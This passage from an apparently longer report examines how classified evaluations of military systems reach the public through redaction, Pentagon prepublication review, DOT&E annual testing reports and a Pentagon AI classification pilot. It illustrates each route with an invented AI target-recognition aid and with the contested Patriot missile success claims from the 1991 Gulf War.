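To prevent this, the reviewer must also black out a number that is harmless in itself, such as the 2.3. As with the tearline, a reader then knows only that the aid could have made as many as 26 errors in the secret conditions. A bar wide enough for only one digit would also reveal that the count is nine or lower. The table assumes that the reviewer removes the 2.3 and makes all the bars the same width.

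| Question | What the redacted text contains | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Task and conditions | The task and the clear weather, but not the other conditions | Partly |
| Trials in each condition | 600 in clear weather and 60 in conditions under a bar | Yes |
| Number of failures | Six in clear weather, and an upper limit overall | Partly |
| Uncertainty | No interval, though a reader can calculate one for clear weather | Partly |
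| Kinds of failure and their harm | Nothing | No |
| Version tested and version in use | Both, and the fact that the agency has not tested the newer one | Yes |
| Who ran the test | An agency independent of the developer | Yes |
| Dissent | That one tester in five dissented, but not why | Partly |

The redacted text is better than the key judgments on trial counts and versions, because the testers had recorded them and the reviewer saw no reason to remove them. It is worse on the matter most likely to concern a civilian, because it hides the fact that the aid sometimes labels civilian vehicles as military, which the key judgments disclose.

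The redaction bars show a reader that the army tested the aid in conditions it will not name, and that one tester objected for reasons it will not print. A sceptical citizen would take that as a warning, but it would also give an enemy a reason to experiment. That risk is an argument for writing a new text with no visible gaps. A stricter reviewer could also remove the sentence about the dissent, either as a deliberative communication or to protect the tester's privacy.

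In the final version, the reviewer blacked out 38 of the 121 words, or 31 percent. If the full report had 20,000 words and these were the only deletions, the army could truthfully say it had declassified 99.8 percent of the report.

Nobody could easily challenge that announcement. The test agency knows what was redacted, but it belongs to the army, and threatening to withhold the report would not sway an army that preferred to publish nothing. A newspaper could sue, as the New York Times did over the Kabul strike, but the Times received its 66 pages more than sixteen months after the strike. After a similar delay, the developer of the aid might have replaced version 3.4 as well.

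## Security review before publication

People who have worked with the Pentagon's secrets must submit what they write about military matters for security review before they publish it. The author usually writes a new text for the public, and officials decide what must be removed. The CIA torture report, by contrast, was written from secret files for readers with security clearances, and reviewers then cut it.

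This gives a dissenting tester a way to reach the public even if the army publishes nothing. Reviewers can remove sentences, but they cannot make anyone publish a text, and they do not certify that what remains is accurate or fair.

### What the reviewers check

The Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review (DOPSR) runs the Pentagon's review programme. According to the Department of War's *Publication Security Review* (2021), DOPSR reviews official documents, defence contractors' work, and books and articles by people who hold or once held a security clearance. For individuals, the duty to submit work for review lasts for life. According to the Department of Defense's answers to frequently asked questions, this duty covers novels about wartime experiences but not books about gardening or cooking.

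Two Department of Defense instructions set the basic rules. *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019), Instruction 5230.09, requires review of official information that concerns military matters or national security and is intended for the public. Instruction 5230.29 sets out the review procedure. Both were still on the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, in September 2026.

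Official texts go through two checks. In the security review, officials look for classified information, controlled unclassified information, and facts that are harmless alone but could together expose a secret. In the policy review, they check that the text is consistent with government policy.

Policy review could easily become a way to suppress bad news, and some rules guard against this. The Pentagon's inspector general is exempt from policy review. The Marine Corps' *MCO 5230.18* (1994) told reviewers not to reject material "solely because its release might reveal administrative error, inefficiency or cause embarrassment". A reviewer who has a second reason can still object, as with the similar ban in Obama's order on classification.

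The Department of Defense published its 2025 guidebook on testing autonomous systems with the word "Cleared" on the cover and a case number, 25-T-3068, on the next page. A reader can tell from the number that the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review (DOPSR) handled the text, but not whether the office removed anything or which other offices it consulted.

Clearance also does not guarantee accuracy. In April 2023 the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review (2023) approved a paper by David Grusch, a former intelligence officer who told Congress in July that the government had secretly recovered craft of non-human origin. The office warned in its letter that approval "does not imply DoD endorsement or factual accuracy of the material".

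### A tester's article goes to review

Suppose that the tester who refused to endorse the target-recognition aid has retired and wants to publish an article. The tester leaves out the striped tarpaulins, which would obviously help an enemy, but includes this paragraph:

> The army has bought an aid that labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. I was one of five testers at its test agency, which is independent of the developer, and the only one who refused to endorse the result. In clear weather the aid mislabelled 6 of 600 vehicles. In smoke, with the video link jammed, it mislabelled 9 of 60, including 5 civilian vehicles that it labelled as military. The army should not use it in smoke. We ran only those 60 trials in smoke, on two afternoons, so we cannot tell how much worse it might get. We tested version 3.1, but units now use version 3.4, which nobody has tested.

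The Department of Defense's *Directive-type Memorandum 24-005* (2024) replaced parts of the two instructions for works that people write privately. As of May 2026, the Department of War's list of such memos gave November 8, 2026, as the memo's expiry date. It is unclear whether the department has renewed it, so the steps below follow the memo as it stood.

The tester must submit the full and final text personally, not through a lawyer or publisher. A serving tester would have to use the army's review office, but a retired one may choose the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review (DOPSR). Articles are due at least 15 business days before publication, technical papers 20 and books 120.

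DOPSR then refers the text to any other office with an interest in the information. Here that is the army, which classified the results and bought the aid, so the army helps decide what its own critic may publish. It probably knows better than anyone which details an enemy could use, but it also has the most to lose from the article.

DOPSR may clear the text as written, clear it with binding amendments, recommendations, or both, or refuse clearance. It can require the removal of classified facts, and also of unclassified ones if the department can show an identifiable risk to national security. Where possible, it offers substitute wording.

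The recommendations are optional. If a secret later turns up in a reviewed text, the department will not take action against an author who submitted the text in good faith and made every change, including the recommended ones. An author who rejected a recommendation loses that protection.

In this example the army has not declassified any of the results, so every count in the article is still secret. DOPSR clears the article with amendments, and the paragraph now reads:

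> The army has bought an aid that labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. I was one of five testers at its test agency, which is independent of the developer, and the only one who refused to endorse the result. The aid was less accurate in some conditions than in others, and I believe we ran too few trials in the harder ones. Units now use a later version than the one we tested.

| Question | What the cleared article contains | Answered? |
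|---|---|---|
| Task and conditions | The task, but not the conditions | Partly |
| Trials in each condition | Nothing | No |
| Number of failures | Nothing | No |
| Uncertainty | One tester's opinion that there were too few trials | Partly |
| Kinds of failure and their harm | Nothing | No |
| Version tested and version in use | That they differ, but not that nobody has tested the newer one | Partly |
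| Who ran the test | An agency independent of the developer | Yes |
| Dissent | That one tester in five dissented, and part of the reason | Partly |

The article reveals less than the redacted report, and its gaps are harder to see. A reader can't tell that the paragraph once gave error counts unless the author chooses to print black bars. With the counts removed, the tester's strongest argument has become an unsupported opinion that the army can dismiss without discussing the evidence.

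The article is also unfair to the army, because neither version mentions that the aid passed its test. Reviewers looking for secrets have no reason to correct that omission.

### What an appeal has to prove

The tester has 30 days to ask DOPSR to reconsider, or 60 days to appeal to a senior Pentagon intelligence official. Under the Department of Defense's memo, either request must include evidence that the government has officially acknowledged, released or declassified the deleted information. A list of newspaper articles is not enough. The memo has no provision for a tester who argues only that a figure is harmless or that it should not have been classified.

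What a critic may say depends on what the army has already published. If the army had released the redacted report, the tester could cite it and restore the 6 errors in 600 clear-weather trials, but not the 9 errors in 60 smoke trials. If it had released only the pooled error rate of 2.3 percent, the tester could repeat that figure but not explain why it is misleading. An army that released only favourable figures would limit its former testers to those figures.

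The tester could still rewrite the deleted passages and resubmit them, which may be more productive than an appeal. For example, the army might accept "The aid sometimes labelled civilian vehicles as military" because it gives no numbers or conditions.

The time limits are only targets. If another office expects to take more than 120 business days on its part of the review, an official at the level of a colonel must explain the delay in writing. Beyond 180 business days, an official at the level of a general must approve an extension. Beyond 240, or about eleven months, an official at that same level must justify the delay to the Pentagon's head of administration. The author may not treat silence as clearance at any stage. The memo sets no deadline for deciding an appeal, and an author must wait for that decision before going to court.

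### Why authors cannot skip the review

Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's activities in South Vietnam, without submitting it for review. When he joined in 1968, he had promised to publish nothing about the CIA without its approval. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that the government was entitled to all his profits from the book. He had already received about $60,000 in advances.

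The government had conceded, for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the book contained no classified information. The majority held that this made no difference, because Snepp had broken his promise to let the CIA check. It reasoned that an agency can recognise dangers that a single former employee cannot, and that foreign sources need to trust the agency to keep secrets. The CIA's director had testified that some sources had stopped working with the CIA after Snepp's book and others like it.

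Three justices dissented. Justice John Paul Stevens pointed out that the CIA would have had to clear the book as it stood, so Snepp had not earned his profits by avoiding review. He doubted the testimony of the director, who had not made clear whether the other books contained secrets. He also warned that a reviewing agency might delay a critical book, or persuade its author to change more than secrecy required.

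### Evidence of delay and needless cuts

Five former employees of national security agencies later challenged the review systems of the Pentagon, the CIA, the National Security Agency and ODNI. They argued that the rules were vague, gave officials too much discretion and set no firm deadlines. Four of them described what had happened to their own books:

| Author | Reviewing agencies | Time taken | Complaint |
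|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Immerman | ODNI and CIA | January to July 2013 | Some cuts covered information that government agencies had already published |
| Timothy Edgar | ODNI, CIA and NSA | October 2016 to January 2017 | Some cuts concerned events after he had left government |
| Mark Fallon | Pentagon | January to August 2017 | Some cuts covered material from unclassified congressional reports |
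| Melvin Goodman | CIA | Eleven months | The changes spared the agency embarrassment |

The fifth, Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine officer, had published her memoir without submitting it and feared punishment.

The government replied that the authors should challenge particular decisions in court, not the whole system. In *Edgar v. Haines*, Judge Niemeyer (2021), writing for a unanimous federal appeals court, allowed the broader challenge but found the review systems constitutional. He compared review to a funnel, in which authors submit a great deal but agencies remove only what is sensitive. He reasoned that public information could still be sensitive because a former official who repeats a rumour may confirm it. The agencies had target times for review, and he found that a few slow reviews of books did not make the whole system unlawful, though he did not decide whether those reviews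 had taken too long.

The courts dismissed the case before anyone had to prove the allegations, and five people who chose to sue are not a representative sample. But Immerman's account is hard to discount because, after he appealed, the agencies let him publish roughly 80 percent of what they had originally cut. Edgar did not appeal, partly because he wanted to avoid delay and stay on good terms with the reviewers. If other authors make the same choice, many needless cuts go undetected.

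Reviews have not become noticeably faster since the ruling. Under Instruction 5230.29, the Pentagon advised authors to submit books at least 30 working days before publication. The 2024 memo raised that to 120 for private works, which may be more realistic. DOPSR warns on its website that books are taking several months because it is receiving more submissions.

### Who can make the government publish

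Instruction 5230.09 appears to favour publication. In it, the Department of Defense states a policy of giving the public and Congress accurate and timely information. But the policy neither names documents that officials must release nor sets a deadline for releasing them. After clearance, the office or person who produced the text is responsible for releasing it. If the army wrote a candid summary of the test, had it cleared and then never released it, the army would not break any of the rules on review.

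Mandatory declassification review puts more pressure on an agency. Anyone may request it for a particular classified document, and under Obama's order the agency must then declassify whatever no longer needs protection and release it unless another law allows withholding. The agency may still conclude that everything must stay secret, because only the review is mandatory. It may also decline to repeat a review it carried out in the past two years.

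A requester who is refused can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Its members come from the State, Defense and Justice departments, the National Archives, ODNI and the national security adviser's staff, so the army would not be the final judge of its own report. But the panel has a backlog, so a ruling could take a long time.

The tester cannot use this process to clear the article, because Obama's order excludes manuscripts that an author must submit for prepublication review. Someone else could use it to request the secret report. The cleared article reveals that the test took place and who ran it, which is often enough to describe the report in a request. An article that leaves out the report's numbers can therefore still lead to the release of some of them.

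GAO has more control over publication because it works for Congress. Agencies can control many of the details, but they do not decide whether GAO publishes. When GAO's auditors write a classified or restricted report, the agencies concerned identify what the public may not see, and GAO can then write a public version without that material. In the public version, GAO normally says that a fuller report exists and describes in general terms what is missing.

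GAO might therefore audit the aid, report publicly that units were using an untested version, and recommend new trials. But GAO usually examines other people's tests instead of running its own, and the public version of the audit could still omit the error rates, just as its public audit of the terrorist watchlist omitted a key total.

### The Pentagon's AI pilot

All these routes depend on officials who decide, page by page, what is secret. In an August 2026 notice, the Pentagon asked companies for ideas on automating this work and put its paper backlog at roughly 140 million pages. One reviewer reading 200 pages a day, 250 days a year, would need about 2,800 years to read them all.

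On October 5, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of an AI system to begin within six months, Lawrence reported. The Air Force developed the system, the Automated Classification Management Environment, and its top civilian official will run the trial. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single authoritative reference for original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now. The Pentagon did not immediately say which AI models it would use.

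A single reference could prevent some of the contradictions that Immerman encountered, because every office would work from the same decision. It would also spread bad decisions further, so if it wrongly listed any mention of smoke as secret, every reviewer would delete those mentions.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told reporters that automation could reduce human errors, and that most information is not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. But he warned that the system might misclassify information faster, and that allies with weaker cybersecurity might receive secrets by mistake. He also questioned the pilot's short duration.

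If the system mislabeled one page in a hundred across the backlog, 1.4 million pages would be wrong. As with the target-recognition aid, the total would matter less than the kinds of error. A secret page marked as harmless could expose a weapon's weakness, and someone would probably notice. Hardly anyone would notice a harmless page marked as secret, because the people who might object could not read it.

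## Public reports by the Pentagon's weapons testers

Congress requires the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) to publish its findings on weapons, including their problems. The office oversees tests of whether new weapons work when ordinary troops use them. Its annual report has entries on individual weapons programmes, many of which summarise classified test reports. The annual report is the closest existing model for a public summary of a classified evaluation of military AI, although the Pentagon removed the links to it in July 2026.

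### A legal duty to report

Congress created the office in 1983. In Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, traced the decision to stories of troops dying in Vietnam while carrying M16 rifles, which the Army had issued despite known problems with jamming. Terrill recounts that in 1986 Congress added live fire testing to the office's duties, following allegations that Army officials had misled it about the Bradley Fighting Vehicle.

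The armed services still run the tests. The office approves the plans for them, observes many of them and writes its own evaluation. It also wrote the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 on testing AI.

The law that POGO quotes requires the director to send Congress an annual report that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". Another law requires the Pentagon to post the reports it must send Congress on a public website. Facts that an enemy could exploit can go into a classified annex. The army has no similar duty to publish tearlines or redacted test reports.

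### What an entry contains

The office gives each system up to three main ratings. A system is operationally effective if troops equipped with it can carry out their missions. It is suitable if it is reliable, available and safe enough to use, and troops have the training they need. It is survivable if it can withstand the attacks it is likely to face, including cyberattacks. The office can also give a partial rating, or state that it has too little data to give a rating.

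DOT&E rates the test as well as the weapon. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year to September 2025, it judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. Reasons for the lower ratings included too little data and tests of systems that differed from the ones troops received. These ratings are valuable to outsiders because a good result from a poor test is weak evidence that a weapon works.

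A typical entry describes the system, its mission and the state of the programme, then covers the adequacy of the tests, the system's performance and the office's recommendations. The office is often precise about which version of a system was tested. The Navy had planned to base a production decision for the MQ-25 Stingray, an unmanned refuelling aircraft, partly on flights of a prototype that Boeing owned and operated. DOT&E's *MQ-25 Stingray Carrier Based Unmanned Aerial System (CBUAS)* called that evidence inadequate because the prototype had a different fuel system and different communications, and Boeing had flown it from a ground station that the fleet will not use.

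When a finding is secret, the entry names the classified report that contains it. Sometimes the rating itself is secret. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)*, an entry on a class of small warships, cites a classified July 2020 report that covers the effectiveness of one variant, but does not disclose whether that variant was effective.

Outsiders can at least use such a pointer to learn what to request. POGO used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain a redacted copy of the office's February 2024 report on six years of combat testing of the F-35 fighter. According to Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024), the report described guns that did not shoot straight and unresolved concerns about cyber defence.

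### An unmanned minesweeper

The Unmanned Influence Sweep System is a crewless boat that tows equipment to set off sea mines with sound and electromagnetic fields. The Navy declared it ready for use in July 2022, based on its own assessment. But the testers rated it "not operationally suitable due to low reliability and availability" in DOT&E's *Unmanned Influence Sweep System (UISS)*, which cites a classified report from June 2022.

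Military Times' *The US has counter-mine ships homeported in the Middle East* (2026) cites the office's 2022 reporting that the system's operational availability, the share of time it was ready for use, was 29 percent. Even with two such boats that broke down independently, at least one would be ready only about half the time.

In its March 2026 report, the office wrote that the boat "remains not operationally suitable". It said it could not rate the effectiveness of the whole minehunting package because the Navy had supplied too little data on two systems that helicopters carry. The Navy's programme office had told the testers that it did not intend to run the missing evaluations.

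In 2025 the Navy retired its four minesweepers in Bahrain and sent littoral combat ships with the new package to the region. In March 2026 Iran reportedly began laying mines in the Strait of Hormuz. Some retired officers told Military Times that the new ships were less capable than the old ones, while another, Mike Sparks, expected the technology to succeed. Because the test reports were public, they could debate the findings as well as the Navy's assurances.

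The 29 percent figure measures only how often the boat was ready for use, not how often it acted correctly once it was running. An AI system could always be ready and still mislabel every object it detected.

### Two versions of the 2021 report

In January 2022 the office produced two versions of its annual report for the first time, one for the public and one, marked as controlled unclassified information, for Congress and government staff. Raymond O'Toole, who had been the acting director, said that some unclassified facts "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands", and that the armed services would decide which ones. The services that bought the weapons could therefore restrict what the testers told the public about them.

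Breaking Defense's *New Pentagon report censors details on weapons programs' performance, flaws* found notes in the public version showing that material on 22 programmes was missing. The entry for the Marine Corps' new heavy helicopter, the CH-53K, described the aircraft and listed test events but included nothing on its performance. The entry for the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* omitted everything on the effectiveness of the combat system.

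POGO obtained the restricted version and published it in March. Outsiders could then compare the restricted and public versions of the same year's report, which they can almost never do with secret reports. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon restricted known info about F-35 in controversial 'controlled' tester report* counted 58 programmes with restricted material, not 22. For at least 36 programmes, including the F-35, the public version had therefore not told readers that anything was missing.

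The most quoted secret was that the F-35 fleet had been available only 61 percent of the time on average, against a target of 65 percent. AIAA's *Pentagon Weapon Tester's Report Highlights F-35 Availability Problems* (2022) gives the reasons for the other 39 percent. Spare parts accounted for 16 points, maintenance for 15 and depot repairs for 8. Much of what the Pentagon had restricted was already familiar:

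| Restricted in the F-35 entry | What outsiders could already find |
|---|---|
| Availability of the fleet | Similar figures in earlier annual reports |
| Number of known deficiencies | Similar counts in earlier annual reports |
| Shortages of engines and spare parts | Congressional hearings and industry statements |
| Weapons the aircraft can carry | A web search |

Dan Grazier, then an analyst at POGO, accepted that some facts about the F-35 should be secret, such as how visible the jet is to radar. He found no such facts among the deletions and thought the Pentagon was avoiding embarrassment. That motive probably explains some of the deletions, but hardly the removal of the list of weapons. Details about the Air Force's Air Operations Center were also restricted, even though it had a good rating. Careless labelling fits these cases better than a plan to hide failures. The comparison is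 also weaker evidence for other programmes, because the F-35 is unusually well documented and more of the information about a less famous weapon may have needed protection.

A reader of the public edition of the report on the minesweeping boat might think its manual was poor, without learning that the crew may be unable to fix the boat at sea. There, DOT&E wrote that maintainers had revealed limitations in their documentation, and told the Navy to follow recommendations printed only in the restricted edition. In the restricted edition, the testers wrote that maintainers had "limited capability to repair" the boat and needed experts for some of the work, according to Breaking Defense (2022).

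House Oversight Democrats (2022) called the public version "significantly watered down". In POGO's *Coalition Calls for Transparency in DOT&E's Annual Weapons Testing Report*, twelve organisations argued that a third category was unnecessary because the law already provided a classified annex for anything an enemy could exploit.

The office returned to a single public report in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's annual weapon test report reverses classification, details major program challenges*, the office's director, Nickolas Guertin, wrote that this complied with "both the spirit and letter" of the law. He still defended the earlier split into public and restricted versions, saying it had let the office tell Congress and the Pentagon more. This is hard to believe for the F-35, since its restricted entry closely resembled the public ones of earlier years.

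The new edition disclosed much more. The 2021 report had restricted information about the performance of the army's augmented-reality goggles, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System. The new one stated publicly that most soldiers in a 2022 test had reported at least one physical symptom, such as nausea or headaches, and that they preferred their existing equipment.

### Fewer testers and a shorter list

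In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office, saying he wanted to save money. Its authorised civilian staff fell from 126 to 30, according to Responsible Statecraft, and Terrill put the budget cut at nearly 80 percent.

The office also reviewed the list of programmes it oversees. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing* (2025) reported a drop from 251 programmes to 152. The office counted 173 systems at the end of September 2025, and it is unclear why the figures differ. Some of the drop came from merging entries, so it overstates the loss of coverage.

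Output held up at first, with 43 reports published in fiscal 2025, compared with the 47 that DOT&E's *Executive Summary* lists for the year before. But the cuts came in the eighth month of that fiscal year, and the number of reports is a poor measure of their quality. In June 2026 GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

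A system that leaves the list can disappear from the public record. Air Launched Effects was an army project for small drones that helicopters could release in swarms. If one drone was lost, the others were meant to divide up its tasks without direct human intervention. In 2024 DOT&E considered the project too immature to assess. In July 2025 the army moved it to a faster purchasing route for urgent needs, and the office stopped overseeing it before the drones had received a rating.

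### The removal of July 2026

DOT&E's website listed every annual report from 2000 to 2025. POGO reported that the office removed the links on July 30, 2026. Amy Henninger, the office's director, ordered the removal, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*. The Pentagon said it had moved the reports to a secure site that requires a Common Access Card, the ID card for military staff and some contractors.

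Officials had hidden the reports before, taking them off the website after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Tom Christie, who directed the office at the time, later told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking had been "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He favoured putting the reports back.

The reason in 2026 was AI, which the Pentagon argued adversaries could use to combine scattered, unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". This is the mosaic effect, made much faster by AI, and the case of the minesweeping boat suggests that the worry is reasonable. An enemy planning to mine a strait could combine the crew's trouble with repairs, the 29 percent availability and the Navy's decision not to finish the tests with another public finding, from 2016, that one of the helicopter systems could not neutralise most of the mines in the Navy's own scenarios.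 Military Times assembled much of this by hand for a single article, and an AI system could attempt the same for every weapon in 26 annual reports.

The argument is a poor reason to remove old reports, though, because any government able to run such an analysis could have downloaded them years ago. POGO found that many of the files were still on the Pentagon's site on August 17 for anyone who knew the address, and it has posted copies on its own website. The removal mainly inconveniences citizens, reporters and congressional staff who had not saved the reports.

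The argument is stronger for new reports, which no adversary has copied yet, but it has no obvious limit. AI can also combine budget documents, hearings and contractors' brochures, so the same reasoning would justify hiding almost anything about a weapon. The office could instead use AI to check drafts for dangerous combinations and move the sentences that create them to the classified annex. If that is not enough, Congress can change the law. POGO sees no way for the Pentagon's security concerns to override the duty to publish.

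Outsiders could read what officials had withheld from the 2021 edition on security grounds, and much of it was harmless. This is better evidence for scepticism than the timing of the cuts to the office. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, told reporters it was "suspicious" that officials had gutted the office before proposing a huge increase in military spending, but the timing proves nothing about motive.

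Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross asked Hegseth for answers by August 26. As far as the public record shows, the Pentagon has not restored the links. An official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether future annual reports would appear only on the secure site.

### Findings without names

Testers can also publish a pattern across many weapons without saying which weapon has which fault. GAO took this approach in its 2018 report on the cybersecurity of weapons. The testing office does something similar in the summary of its annual report, alongside the entries that name systems:

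| Rating | Fiscal 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Operationally effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 89 of 167 (53%) |
| Operationally suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 40 of 132 (30%) |

Over the long run, about half of the systems that reached a rating were not fully effective, and fewer than a third were fully survivable, so the Pentagon's buying a weapon doesn't show that it works. The changes in 2025 may be due to chance. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for 4 successes out of 11 is 11 to 69 percent, and the earlier figure of 53 percent is well within it.

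For military AI, the office could write that several of the aids it tested had met their accuracy requirements overall but failed them in smoke, and that troops were using untested versions of some of them. Congress would learn that aids with passing overall scores shared a weakness, but an enemy would not learn which aids to attack. A soldier or an ally who relied on one particular aid would still not know whether to trust it. The method also fails when there are few systems. If an army owns only one target-recognition aid, everyone knows which one the report describes.

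### An entry for the target-recognition aid

Suppose that the invented aid is on the oversight list. A candid entry in the office's usual format might read:

> **System and mission.** The aid labels vehicles in drone video as military or civilian. A human operator sees the label and decides what to do.
>
> **Program.** Units now use version 3.4.
>
> **Test adequacy.** The army's operational test agency, which is independent of the developer, tested version 3.1. It ran 600 trials in clear weather and 60 in smoke with the video link jammed. The testing was partially adequate. All the smoke trials took place on the same two afternoons, and nobody has tested version 3.4.
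>
> **Effectiveness.** The aid is partially operationally effective. It met the army's requirement to mislabel fewer than 5 percent of vehicles overall, but not in smoke and jamming, where it labelled some civilian vehicles as military. The classified report gives the error rates.
>
> **Suitability.** There are not enough data to determine suitability.
>
> **Survivability.** The classified report assesses the aid's vulnerability to deception.
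>
> **Recommendations.** The army should test version 3.4 in smoke, on more days, before units use it in those conditions. It should also address the recommendations in the classified report.

| Question | What the entry contains | Answered? |
|---|---|---|
| Task and conditions | The task and both sets of conditions | Yes |
| Trials in each condition | 600 and 60 | Yes |
| Number of failures | The aid met the 5 percent limit overall and missed it in smoke | Partly |
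| Uncertainty | A warning about the two afternoons, but no interval | Partly |
| Kinds of failure and their harm | Civilian vehicles labelled as military, but not how often, and nothing on tarpaulins | Partly |
| Version tested and version in use | Both, and the fact that nobody has tested the newer one | Yes |
| Who ran the test | The army's independent agency, with a separate evaluation by the office | Yes |
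| Dissent | A less favourable rating than the army's pass, but nothing on the tester who objected | Partly |

The entry fully answers four of the eight questions, more than any of the earlier texts. Its main advantage is the partial rating, which lets the office mark a system down for performing badly in conditions that matter in war, regardless of its average performance.

Without the error rates, readers can tell only that the aid's error rate in smoke was between 5 and 53 percent. The aid must have made at least 3 errors in the 60 smoke trials, because it missed the limit there, and no more than 32 errors in total, because it passed overall. The office could narrow this range by publishing the count of nine errors, much as it published the boat's 29 percent.

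Under the 2021 edition's rules, the army could have restricted everything under "Effectiveness" and most of the recommendations. The public would have read a description of the aid and a list of trials.

The aid might also never get an entry. The office puts a programme on its list if it is expensive enough, if Congress or the Pentagon takes a strong interest in it, or if it provides a critical capability in combat. Cheap software could fail to meet any of these criteria. Even if the aid qualified, the developer could retrain it several times between the annual reports.

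## The Patriot missile system in two public accounts

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks targets by radar and can engage them largely automatically. Raytheon builds it, and the US Army has used it since the 1980s. Its software follows rules that engineers wrote, whereas many AI models learn from data. But like the users of those models, Patriot crews have to decide how far to trust the system.

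American officials have twice given the public a short account of how Patriot performed in a war while keeping most of the evidence secret. In 1991 they claimed near-perfect success against Iraqi missiles, which they later had to scale back. In 2005 a Pentagon advisory board released a much franker summary of its secret report on the 2003 invasion of Iraq, during which Patriot crews had shot down two friendly aircraft.

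### A success rate that kept falling

In early 1991, Iraq fired about 80 modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Patriot batteries engaged 47 of them, meaning they fired at least one interceptor at each. On February 15, President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon's factory, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!"

The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed* compared that speech with later, lower claims. Hildreth's *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (1992) and the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War* recorded the Army's own revisions.

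| Date | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 1991 | President Bush | 41 of 42 Scuds intercepted (98%) |
| December 1991 | Army | Over 80% success in Saudi Arabia, over 50% in Israel |
| April 1992 | Army | 70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel, with high confidence that Patriot destroyed 25% of the warheads |
| September 1992 | GAO | Strongest evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9% of engagements |

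The definition of success also changed. In February 1992 the Army's project manager counted Patriot as successful if it destroyed or disabled a Scud's warhead, or pushed the Scud off course so that it landed outside the protected area. The April figures of 70 and 40 percent covered Scuds that Patriot had hit but not necessarily destroyed. The Monitor still reported that the interceptors had "destroyed" those percentages of their targets.

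The first claims of Patriot's success were probably honest mistakes. Patriot's computer recorded a "probable kill" when an interceptor exploded near where it expected the target to be, but it could not detect whether the explosion had done any damage. According to the House Committee on Government Operations, an interceptor could explode at six times the maximum effective distance from its target and still be recorded as a probable kill. Scuds also broke up as they fell, and the batteries fired at least 45 percent of their 158 interceptors at debris or false targets. The committee thought that many of the people who announced the successes, including Bush, did not know the claims were false.

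### What auditors found in the secret files

In April 1992 the Army's claims and most of its data were still classified, but congressional analysts and auditors could examine the files and criticise the Army's method in public without revealing what the files contained.

Davis (1992) testified for GAO in *Operation Desert Storm* that the two main documents did not support the Army's overall success rate of about 70 percent. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled from telephone calls. In several instances, crews had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched. The manager responsible told GAO that he had never meant the spreadsheet to measure performance.

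The other document was a draft laboratory report on ground damage. One engineer gathered evidence for it during 24 days in Saudi Arabia, reaching the craters days or weeks after impact, when they had often been filled in. The report covered about a third of the Saudi engagements. It counted a warhead as destroyed by Patriot if nobody had found damage, even though some units had not looked for any.

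Hildreth, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, thought that assumption was reasonable in a city but weak in a desert. In about a fifth of the claimed warhead kills, the warhead could have been heading for open or thinly populated land. He also criticised the Army for having no category for doubtful cases. It scored every engagement as a warhead kill, a "mission kill" (a diverted Scud) or no kill, and he suggested adding "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown".

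In September 1992, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* sorted the 47 engagements by the quality of the evidence. About 9 percent (about four engagements) had strong evidence, such as a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it. Another 16 percent (about eight) had weaker evidence, such as computer data showing an interception together with no reported ground damage.

GAO concluded only that nobody could know Patriot's success rate with any precision, because the Army had not collected the necessary data, but the 9 percent figure is often mistaken for that rate. A confidence interval would not help, since the binomial formula requires knowing which trials succeeded. The denominator is also easy to confuse. An abstract of the audit gives the figure as 9 percent of Patriot "launches" in one paragraph and 9 percent of engagements in the next. Nine percent of the 158 launches would be 14 successes,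 not four.

### The Army's case

Major General Jay Garner told the House subcommittee that the Army knew Patriot had been operationally successful but had no scientific proof. Its officers had collected what data they could while fighting a war. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Army owned three interceptors designed to destroy missile warheads, and Patriot could not engage Iraq's faster Scuds. The Army and its contractor changed the software in less than a week.

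Raytheon's Robert Stein argued that people should judge Patriot by what happened in the war. The coalition held together, Israel stayed out, and Iraq did not kill large numbers of civilians. Charles Zraket, a former head of the research organisation MITRE, added that a Scud warhead carried 500 to 600 pounds of explosive, enough to demolish almost any house. He reasoned that if dozens of Scuds fell on inhabited areas without causing such damage, something must have stopped the warheads.

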